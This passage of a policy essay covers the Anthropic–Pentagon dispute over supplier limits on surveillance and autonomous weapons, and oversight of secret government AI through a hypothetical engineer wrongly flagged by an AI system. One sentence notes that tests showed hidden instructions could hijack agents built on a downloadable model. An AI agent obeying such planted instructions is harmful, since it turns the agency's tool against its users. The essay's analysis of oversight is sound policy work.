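Both rulings can stand, because the laws define risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while the majority saw a customer rejecting a company over a contract term. Hegseth's announcement, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", supports Lin's view, though the months of negotiation over the wording of that term support the majority's.

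On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they were presumably chosen because they were memorable. The case was still open in mid-November.

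The government never stopped dealing with Anthropic. By April, the NSA, though part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cites. By December it was also discussing the encryption flaws with Anthropic.

### Who should decide

Hegseth argues on democratic grounds that a company that forbids a lawful use takes a decision that belongs to the people's representatives, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. There is also a practical argument that an agency with eight suppliers could face eight different lists of forbidden uses, written by people who cannot see the secret facts of a crisis. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, stresses the uncertainty this creates for commanders. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) also accepts that a company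 may criticise the government and "decline its business".

Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. Both sides accept that Anthropic may refuse and that the Pentagon may stop buying, so the dispute is about whether the government may also label the company a threat. Henderson warned that a replacement supplier would then have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. The argument from democracy supports the government's right to buy elsewhere, but it does not show that a seller commits sabotage by setting conditions.

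The case for letting suppliers set limits is different for autonomous weapons and for surveillance. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic was making a claim about its own product, which it has studied more closely than any customer. That deserves some deference, as would a manufacturer's warning that an engine was unsafe above a certain altitude. Anthropic's claim can also be tested, and it may stop being true as models improve. On surveillance, the company knows how much its model can do with a large collection of records, but it has no special standing to decide how much privacy Americans should have.

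Its best argument there is that an act is often lawful only because no one has yet made it illegal. In secret work, the agency's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and a court may not hear about it for years, if ever.

Legally purchased data about citizens is a good test of both arguments. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records. American agencies have bought such data without the warrant they would generally need to demand similar records from a phone company. Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for 50 million Americans. An analyst might need an hour to work out from one person's records where they live, work and worship, and which doctors they visit. Doing this for everyone would take 25,000 analysts a full year. If a model could do it for one cent per person, the whole job would cost $500,000.

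The law would be the same in both cases. What protected people before was the cost of the analysts, and no legislature ever voted on whether that protection should disappear. Each of the limits described above treats the search differently:

| Limit | Would it allow the search? |
|---|---|
| Biden's framework | Yes, unless it tracked people solely for exercising their rights. Labelling someone a threat would require an assessment first |
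| NSPM-11 | Yes, if it was lawful and somebody authorised it |
| A contract for "all lawful uses" | Yes, if it was lawful |
| Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance | Probably not, although an agency could argue that analysing records it already owns is not surveillance |

The democratic argument is weak in this case because the elected government has not really decided. Congress has not approved searches on this scale, and an agency would be relying on a gap in the law. Amodei is right here that the law lags behind the technology.

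But his remedy works badly. Anthropic could not have seen the search or stopped it. A breach would probably be discovered only if someone inside the agency reported it, although the written limit would at least give that person something to cite. The agency could also run the search on a rival's model. Project Maven continued without Google in the same way, and Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers did not share his concerns. A supplier's refusal is most useful for alerting the public, and the Anthropic dispute has drawn a lot of attention. Nguyen concludes that Congress should have the authority to set the limits. That is probably right, but until Congress acts, the choice is between a company's judgement and an agency's, and a supplier's right to refuse does the agency little harm as long as it can buy from others.

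A supplier can enforce its limits more effectively when it also runs the computers. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The next month Microsoft cut off some of the storage and AI services that an Israeli defence ministry unit was using, saying that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. But Microsoft had needed journalists to alert it, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 would forbid an American agency to leave a supplier with the power to cut off a system that the agency's staff depend on.

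### Depending on one supplier, or none

The removal of Claude showed how awkward it is to depend on a supplier. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable risk but also required it to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers presented this as a contradiction. A customer can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other, but the requirement is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage in the middle of a war.

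In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Having several suppliers protects an agency well if one of them withdraws. If each of three suppliers had a 5% chance of being unavailable when a crisis came, and these risks were independent, all three would be unavailable in only one of every 8,000 crises. The risks are not fully independent, because suppliers may use the same cloud company or object to the same request. More suppliers give little protection against shared mistakes, and models from different companies often make the same errors.

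A warning unit learns how far to trust a model by comparing hundreds of the model's forecasts with what happened. If it changes models, it has to build a new record, because even equally accurate models can differ in calibration. An agency that had to replace its model within six months would have few forecasts with known outcomes by which to judge the new one. It could avoid this by having a second supplier's model answer every question from the start, even if nobody used the answers.

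Building its own model would end an agency's dependence on suppliers, and NSPM-11 allows it, but competing with the leading companies would be extremely expensive. One of the largest computing clusters the industry has predicted would cost more than the whole national intelligence budget requested for 2027. A cheaper option is to adapt a publicly downloadable model on the agency's own computers, where no company could switch it off. The agency would have to do its own safety testing, and the American tests of DeepSeek showed how easily hidden instructions could hijack AI agents built on such a model. For a narrow job, such as finding ships in satellite pictures, a small model trained in-house may be good enough.

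An agency that has its own in-house model also has no supplier to object to how it uses the model. Microsoft could not have used its terms of use to limit what Unit 8200 asked its own language model.

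## Checking systems that are secret

An agency that runs its own model answers only to the law and to the bodies that enforce it, which are supposed to hold the agency accountable. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens published a definition of accountability in 2007 in which someone has to explain and justify a decision, and someone else has to be able to ask questions, pass judgement and impose a consequence, such as a dismissal, a smaller budget or an order to delete data. When the work is secret, the overseer first has to learn that a decision was made.

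Suppose an AI system at an American agency reads intercepted messages and flags an engineer in Ohio because her messages to a cousin abroad about industrial pumps resemble those of people who buy parts for a foreign weapons programme. An analyst reads the system's summary and agrees. The FBI watches her for a year, using messages the government already holds, location records it has bought and occasionally a car outside her house. She has done nothing wrong, so the FBI finds nothing and closes the file. Would anyone outside the agency learn that the system had made a mistake?

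### Why nobody complains

Legislators mostly wait for complaints. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire-alarm" oversight, and contrasted it with "police patrols", in which overseers search for problems themselves at much greater expense. People under secret surveillance can't raise the alarm because they don't know they are being watched. The government has to tell defendants when it uses evidence from intelligence surveillance against them, but that rule doesn't cover people who are never charged. So people the government wrongly suspected and then dropped are the least likely to find out.

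Suspicion alone would not give her the right to sue either. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against American surveillance law, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to.

If an overseer did open the file, the use of AI would make the case harder to judge. A log can record which messages the system read, what it wrote and when. It may not show why the system picked out the engineer, and the reasons a language model gives may be plausible but have little to do with how it reached the answer. A reviewer could learn more by experimenting, for example by removing the cousin's messages and checking whether the system still flags her. That works only if the agency has kept the same version of the model and everything it read.

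It is also unclear who should answer for the mistake. The analyst relied on an approved tool, the supervisor relied on the analyst, and the supplier sold a general-purpose model and never saw the messages. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads answerable. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar Pentagon principle that its staff remain responsible for the AI they use, and adds that such principles are often hard to turn into concrete actions.

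The law of war crimes has a related problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites an appeal ruling by the Yugoslavia tribunal that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough to make a commander guilty. A supervisor who knows that a system is wrong one time in ten could likewise say that nothing suggested it was wrong about this engineer.

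### The American overseers

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, and the law requires the agencies to keep both "fully and currently informed". The committees can question officials, read secret documents and recommend cutting a programme's funding. Congress ended Total Information Awareness by cutting its funding, although much of the work continued in secret.

Members of intelligence oversight committees usually can't tell the public what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In an open hearing, he asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden could not reveal why he knew this was false. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks, and Clapper kept his job.

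Wyden now complains that he can't get a debate even in closed session. In May 2026 he proposed two changes to the classified part of the annual intelligence bill. The chairman ruled that he had missed the deadline, and the committee backed the chairman by 9 votes to 8. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, Wyden had filed the changes five days before the meeting and could not recall a similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. The public cannot know whether the activities that troubled him involve AI. The bill would also end Senate confirmation of the top lawyers at the CIA and the ODNI, who are often the first to decide whether a new use of AI is legal. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will take control of the committees in January.

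Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they can read files and interview staff, and they have found abuses that nobody outside could have seen. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused intercepts, often to spy on partners or former partners. Several came to light because the culprits confessed. Inspectors cannot rely on confessions to find analysts who wrongly trust an AI summary, because those analysts don't know they have made a mistake.

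The closest real parallel to the engineer's case is the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, which did not involve AI. The FBI monitored Page from October 2016 under four successive court orders that together lasted nearly a year. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications for those orders. He then checked 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all had apparent errors. An FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page. Every step of the sequence eventually worked, but Page was at the centre of a national scandal, and an unknown engineer would not get the same attention.

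In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, whose remit covers the NSA. A judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. Their successors have the same legal powers but know that their predecessors were dismissed.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is in principle the strongest American check, because it can refuse an application. Its 11 judges normally hear only from the government. As the Page case showed, a judge reading a well-written application is unlikely to notice that the FBI left out a fact. The court does better with patterns, such as the more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intercepted messages that it described in an opinion released in 2023. Justice Department auditors could find those searches because the FBI's system had recorded who searched for what.

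The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was the body best suited to judging whether a secret system works. In 2014 it examined the bulk phone records programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. In 2024 the board was studying AI in counterterrorism. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left one member, two short of a quorum. A judge ordered the government to reinstate two of them, but an appeals court blocked the order.

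### Section 702 expires, and the collection continues

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American phone and internet companies, without a separate warrant for each target. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search parts of it for those Americans' names. If the engineer's cousin is a target, the collection probably includes her messages to him.

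The law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes how in April the House passed a three-year renewal that stalled in the Senate, then voted down a short extension the day before the deadline. Some Republicans wanted the government to get a warrant before searching the collection for an American's messages. In *Keep Pushing*, a post for the campaign group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) called a warrant for FBI access the minimum that reformers would accept. Most Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, the president's temporary choice to lead the intelligence community, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* also reported that the choice had complicated the renewal.

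Before the deadline, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that roughly 65% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. The lapse did not test that claim, because the collection never stopped. The surveillance court had approved the programme for another year in March, and the government relies on that approval to continue collecting. In July, Roll Call noted that nobody had yet tested in court whether the approval allows this after the lapse. As of November, the existing orders ran until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

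By then some supporters of Section 702 hoped to renew it before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a Republican senator's plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House committee, wanted Section 702 renewed before January because he expected a later version to be "a very different 702". Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Negotiators released the defence bill's text on 8 December, but it had not become law, so the programme still relied on the existing court orders.

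None of these events settled how agencies may use AI on the messages they have collected. The law defines a query as the use of "one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or about Americans. An FBI officer who types in the engineer's email address has clearly made a query. It is much less clear whether an officer makes one by asking an AI agent to find anyone in the collection who might be buying parts for a weapons programme. The agent might read thousands of messages in order, without searching for any American by name, and return the engineer's.

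A warrant rule that covered only searches for named Americans would therefore come too late to prevent the flag, but it would still help her afterwards. To search the collection for the rest of her messages, the FBI would have to show a judge probable cause, and a resemblance to other buyers of pumps would probably not be enough. However, the FBI could keep following her through location records it had bought.

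Software has already caused a dispute of this kind. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that FBI staff had used a filter to pick out particular people's messages without the system treating this as a query. The official count of FBI searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, so what the count leaves out matters. Congress could close the gap by defining a query to include any process that selects an American's messages and shows them to an official. The agencies could reasonably object that this would also cover the routine reading of a foreign target's inbox. A workable rule would have to distinguish messages an analyst comes across from those a machine has singled out.

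### What the intelligence bills would add

Neither chamber's intelligence bill had become law by 8 December 2026. That day the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, but some provisions are removed before it does. The previous year's final version left out the House's reforms of open-source intelligence, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

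The Senate committee's version, S. 4615, which also contains the Taiwan task force, has the most detailed plans for AI. Title VII of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the following:

| Subject | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| New uses of AI | Every 180 days until October 2032, the Director of National Intelligence sends the committees a classified report on new uses that agencies are considering for the coming year, with risks and tests |
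| Lethal targeting | The director reviews the policies and workflows for AI-assisted intelligence behind lethal strikes, and reports within 180 days |
| Labels | Intelligence useful for lethal targeting carries a visible label with the AI model, its task and a person to contact |
| AI agents | The director reviews agents' access to secret data within a year, then issues guidance and considers rules on logging their actions and reversing harmful ones |
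| Escalation | IARPA simulates ways in which AI could escalate a crisis by accident |
| Threats to developers | For three years, the NSA's AI Security Center shares intelligence with AI companies that serve the government |

The reports on new uses are probably the most valuable item. Committees usually hear about a system once it is running, after the agency has spent the money and come to depend on it. A report a year ahead would let them ask for better tests while the system was still cheap to change. But one trigger for a report would be a "high-impact" use as executive policy defines it, and NSPM-11 left that definition to officials. A narrow definition would mean fewer reports.

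Several other provisions would not cover the engineer's case because of how the bill defines its terms. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, says his amendment would require all outputs from an AI system to be clearly marked, but the text covers only intelligence that could help with lethal targeting. For everything else, officials would only study whether to identify AI-made material, so the summary in the engineer's file might carry no label.

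The bill's rules on agents exclude systems that only advise a human operator. If the system that flagged her ran its own searches, any new logging rules might cover it, and the director's review would have to examine how well its actions can be traced to a particular cleared person. Neither would apply if it only scored messages that somebody else had collected. The bill also requires a process for tracking AI "incidents", but it defines these as breaches of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so flagging the wrong woman would probably not count if the system worked as designed.

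The escalation research would cover the right subjects, including decisions too rushed for independent checking and analysis that neglects other explanations. But IARPA could start as late as 90 days after the bill became law and would have to brief Congress by day 180, so it might have only three months for the work. Threat information that AI companies shared with the government under the programme would be exempt from public records requests, which may encourage companies to report attacks but would also hide their reports from journalists. The NSA could not exclude a company for its political views, which would matter to a supplier in Anthropic's position.

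Outside Title VII, the bill would write the intelligence community's analytic standards into law. This might help the engineer more than the labels would, because a reviewer could ask whether the analyst had considered that the engineer might have an innocent reason for writing about pumps.

The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, to advise the director and lead its AI strategy. The Biden administration appointed one, but Federal News Network found that the post had no basis in law and it was unclear whether anyone still held it. The Senate bill would give that officer several jobs, including checking how the agencies test AI, so the bills would work better together.

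The House Intelligence Committee also wants to give the intelligence community's inspector general the law-enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, argues that an inspector with such powers could have found past abuses sooner, preserved the evidence and protected whistleblowers. That is plausible for fraud or deliberate spying on a rival, but powers of arrest do little to uncover a mistake that everyone involved made in good faith.

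### British judges, Dutch inspectors and two exemptions

In Britain, a judge must approve much surveillance before it starts. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant for interception, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must also approve it. A targeted warrant lasts six months unless renewed. Agencies also need this kind of warrant to search a bulk collection for the content of messages sent by a known person in Britain, which is close to what American reformers want. But that rule applies only when officials select messages by criteria that refer to the person, so an AI system that looks for a pattern raises the same difficulty as in America.

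In Britain, if the commissioner in charge learns that an agency's error has seriously harmed someone, the commissioner must also inform the victim if disclosure is in the public interest. An "error" here means a failure to follow the rules, so it would not include a case where the agency obtained a proper warrant because of a mistaken AI score. The engineer could take her suspicion to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret files. If the tribunal found no unlawful surveillance, it would tell her only that it had not ruled in her favour.

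The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB reviews a minister's permission for the most intrusive methods before the services use them, and can block it. The CTIVD inspects operations during and after they take place, and handles complaints. Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD in investigations of countries with hostile hacking programmes, and has given the CTIVD the power to stop an operation under way. This suits AI because a system's behaviour can change after approval, and checks made only at the start would miss this.

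Two other Dutch rules are directly relevant to the engineer. The first is that the services may not take measures against a person solely on the basis of automated data analysis. An analyst who approves every flag in 20 seconds would satisfy the wording of this rule but not its purpose. The second is that five years after certain methods end, including targeted interception, the minister must consider whether the person can be told. There are wide exceptions for sources, methods and relations with other countries, but a minister who refuses must inform the CTIVD, so at least someone outside the service knows of the case.

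European AI law would add little. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The act would cover the same system if police used it in an ordinary investigation. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, leaves out national defence and does not require countries to apply it to national security work, though they are still supposed to respect human rights law there. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that bulk interception needs safeguards at every stage. That case law probably protects people from secret AI more than either exemption suggests.

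### Telling legislators within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a stricter duty to inform. A government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would state who authorised the operation, confirm that someone had weighed the likely harm, and list the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private, because a false story is harder to keep up under questioning than to write in a memo. It would then publish a censored finding.

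Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice, and then only for operations run under intelligence law. Britain's committee generally may not examine operations in progress, and Australia's may not examine any particular operation, whether past, present or planned. Governments gave these committees access to secrets partly because the committees would stay out of live operations. Three separate runs of a language model, given the relevant laws but not the paper, reached the same conclusion about how many bodies qualified, but they matched the paper's coding exactly on only 53% of individual points.

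American law is uneven too. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 48 hours about sensitive military operations, such as a raid to kill or capture one person, but it can cover three months of offensive cyber operations in a single briefing. Malik and colleagues propose requiring a notice for each deployment instead, which seems a modest request.

Their three case studies are weaker support for the plan. Two concern Russia and China, whose legislatures do not check their security services in any case. The paper also calls China's Volt Typhoon intrusions "AI-driven", although the published evidence describes human operators using ordinary network tools. The paper acknowledges a loophole in the proposal. If the duty begins only when officials formally decide that a system meets the definition, they can avoid it by never making that decision. Malik and colleagues would therefore attach the duty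 to the authorisation itself.

They borrow a good idea from Canada, where a minister can stop parliamentarians from reviewing a live operation but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. The same rule could apply to surveillance, which their plan does not cover. The FBI's year-long surveillance of the engineer would stay secret while it lasted, and someone outside the FBI would have the right to examine it afterwards.

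### Who would find out about the engineer

| Rule or reform | Would anyone outside the agency learn that the flag was wrong? |
|---|---|
| Reports on new uses of AI | No. The committees would learn that the system exists |
| Logs of AI agents' actions | Only if the rules covered this system and an outside auditor chose her file |
| More powers for the inspector general | Only if somebody had already raised a suspicion |
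| A warrant to search for Americans' messages | A judge might see that the evidence was thin, if the FBI applied |
| 72-hour notice to legislators | No. It covers offensive cyber operations |
| British duty to tell victims | Only if the agency had also broken a rule |
| Dutch review after five years | Perhaps, if the FBI had used one of the methods it covers |

Most of these rules give overseers information about a system or about misconduct, but the engineer's case is an honest mistake about one person. The FBI may never recognise the mistake, because its file would show only that a year of surveillance found no evidence of a crime, and the same could be true of a careful spy.

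The simplest reform would be to have an independent reviewer read the closed files. Suppose the system's flags lead the FBI to watch 400 people a year, and it closes 300 of those cases without finding anything. A reviewer who read 30 of the closed files at random would have only a 10% chance of reading the engineer's. But if one closed case in five came from the same fault, such as treating any talk of pumps as suspicious, the reviewer would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one example. Two people, each reading one file a day, could read all 300 in less than a year. That would cost far less than watching 300 people, and it would give the agency a much-needed estimate of how often its alarms are wrong.

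The reviewer should work from the original messages, not the AI's summary, and should be able to order the FBI to delete what it gathered. An inspector general's office could review the messages now. A restored privacy board could check that office's work and publish the totals.

### The price of telling

Agencies object that disclosure helps the people they are looking for. If al-Qaeda's couriers had known that switching off their phones attracted the NSA's attention, they could have left them on. Letters to people whom an agency has cleared could reveal whom it still suspects. If a hostile service sent ten agents abroad and eight received letters after five years, it would have good reason to worry about the other two. Foreign partners may also share less if they expect their secrets to reach a committee, and every extra person with access increases the risk of a leak.

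Delay can also be dangerous. An intruder in a computer network now needs about half an hour to spread, so a judge's approval the next morning would come too late. British law lets an urgent warrant take effect at once, but a commissioner must decide whether to approve it within three working days. In the United States, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance but must apply to the court within seven days. Repeated reviews may also make analysts timid, and a system that wrongly clears a real weapons buyer could do far more harm than one that wrongly flags an engineer.

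These objections are strong reasons not to tell the public about a live operation, and fairly strong reasons not to require a judge's approval before every search. They are much weaker reasons to stop a cleared reviewer from reading closed files, because the surveillance is over and the secrets stay inside the government. They also don't justify never telling the people affected. When American police tap a suspect's phone in a criminal case, the judge must normally ensure that the suspect is told within 90 days of the tap ending, charged or not, but can postpone the notice for good cause. Intelligence agencies would need a longer delay and wider exceptions, much as the Dutch have. No comparable American law would require anyone to notify the engineer.
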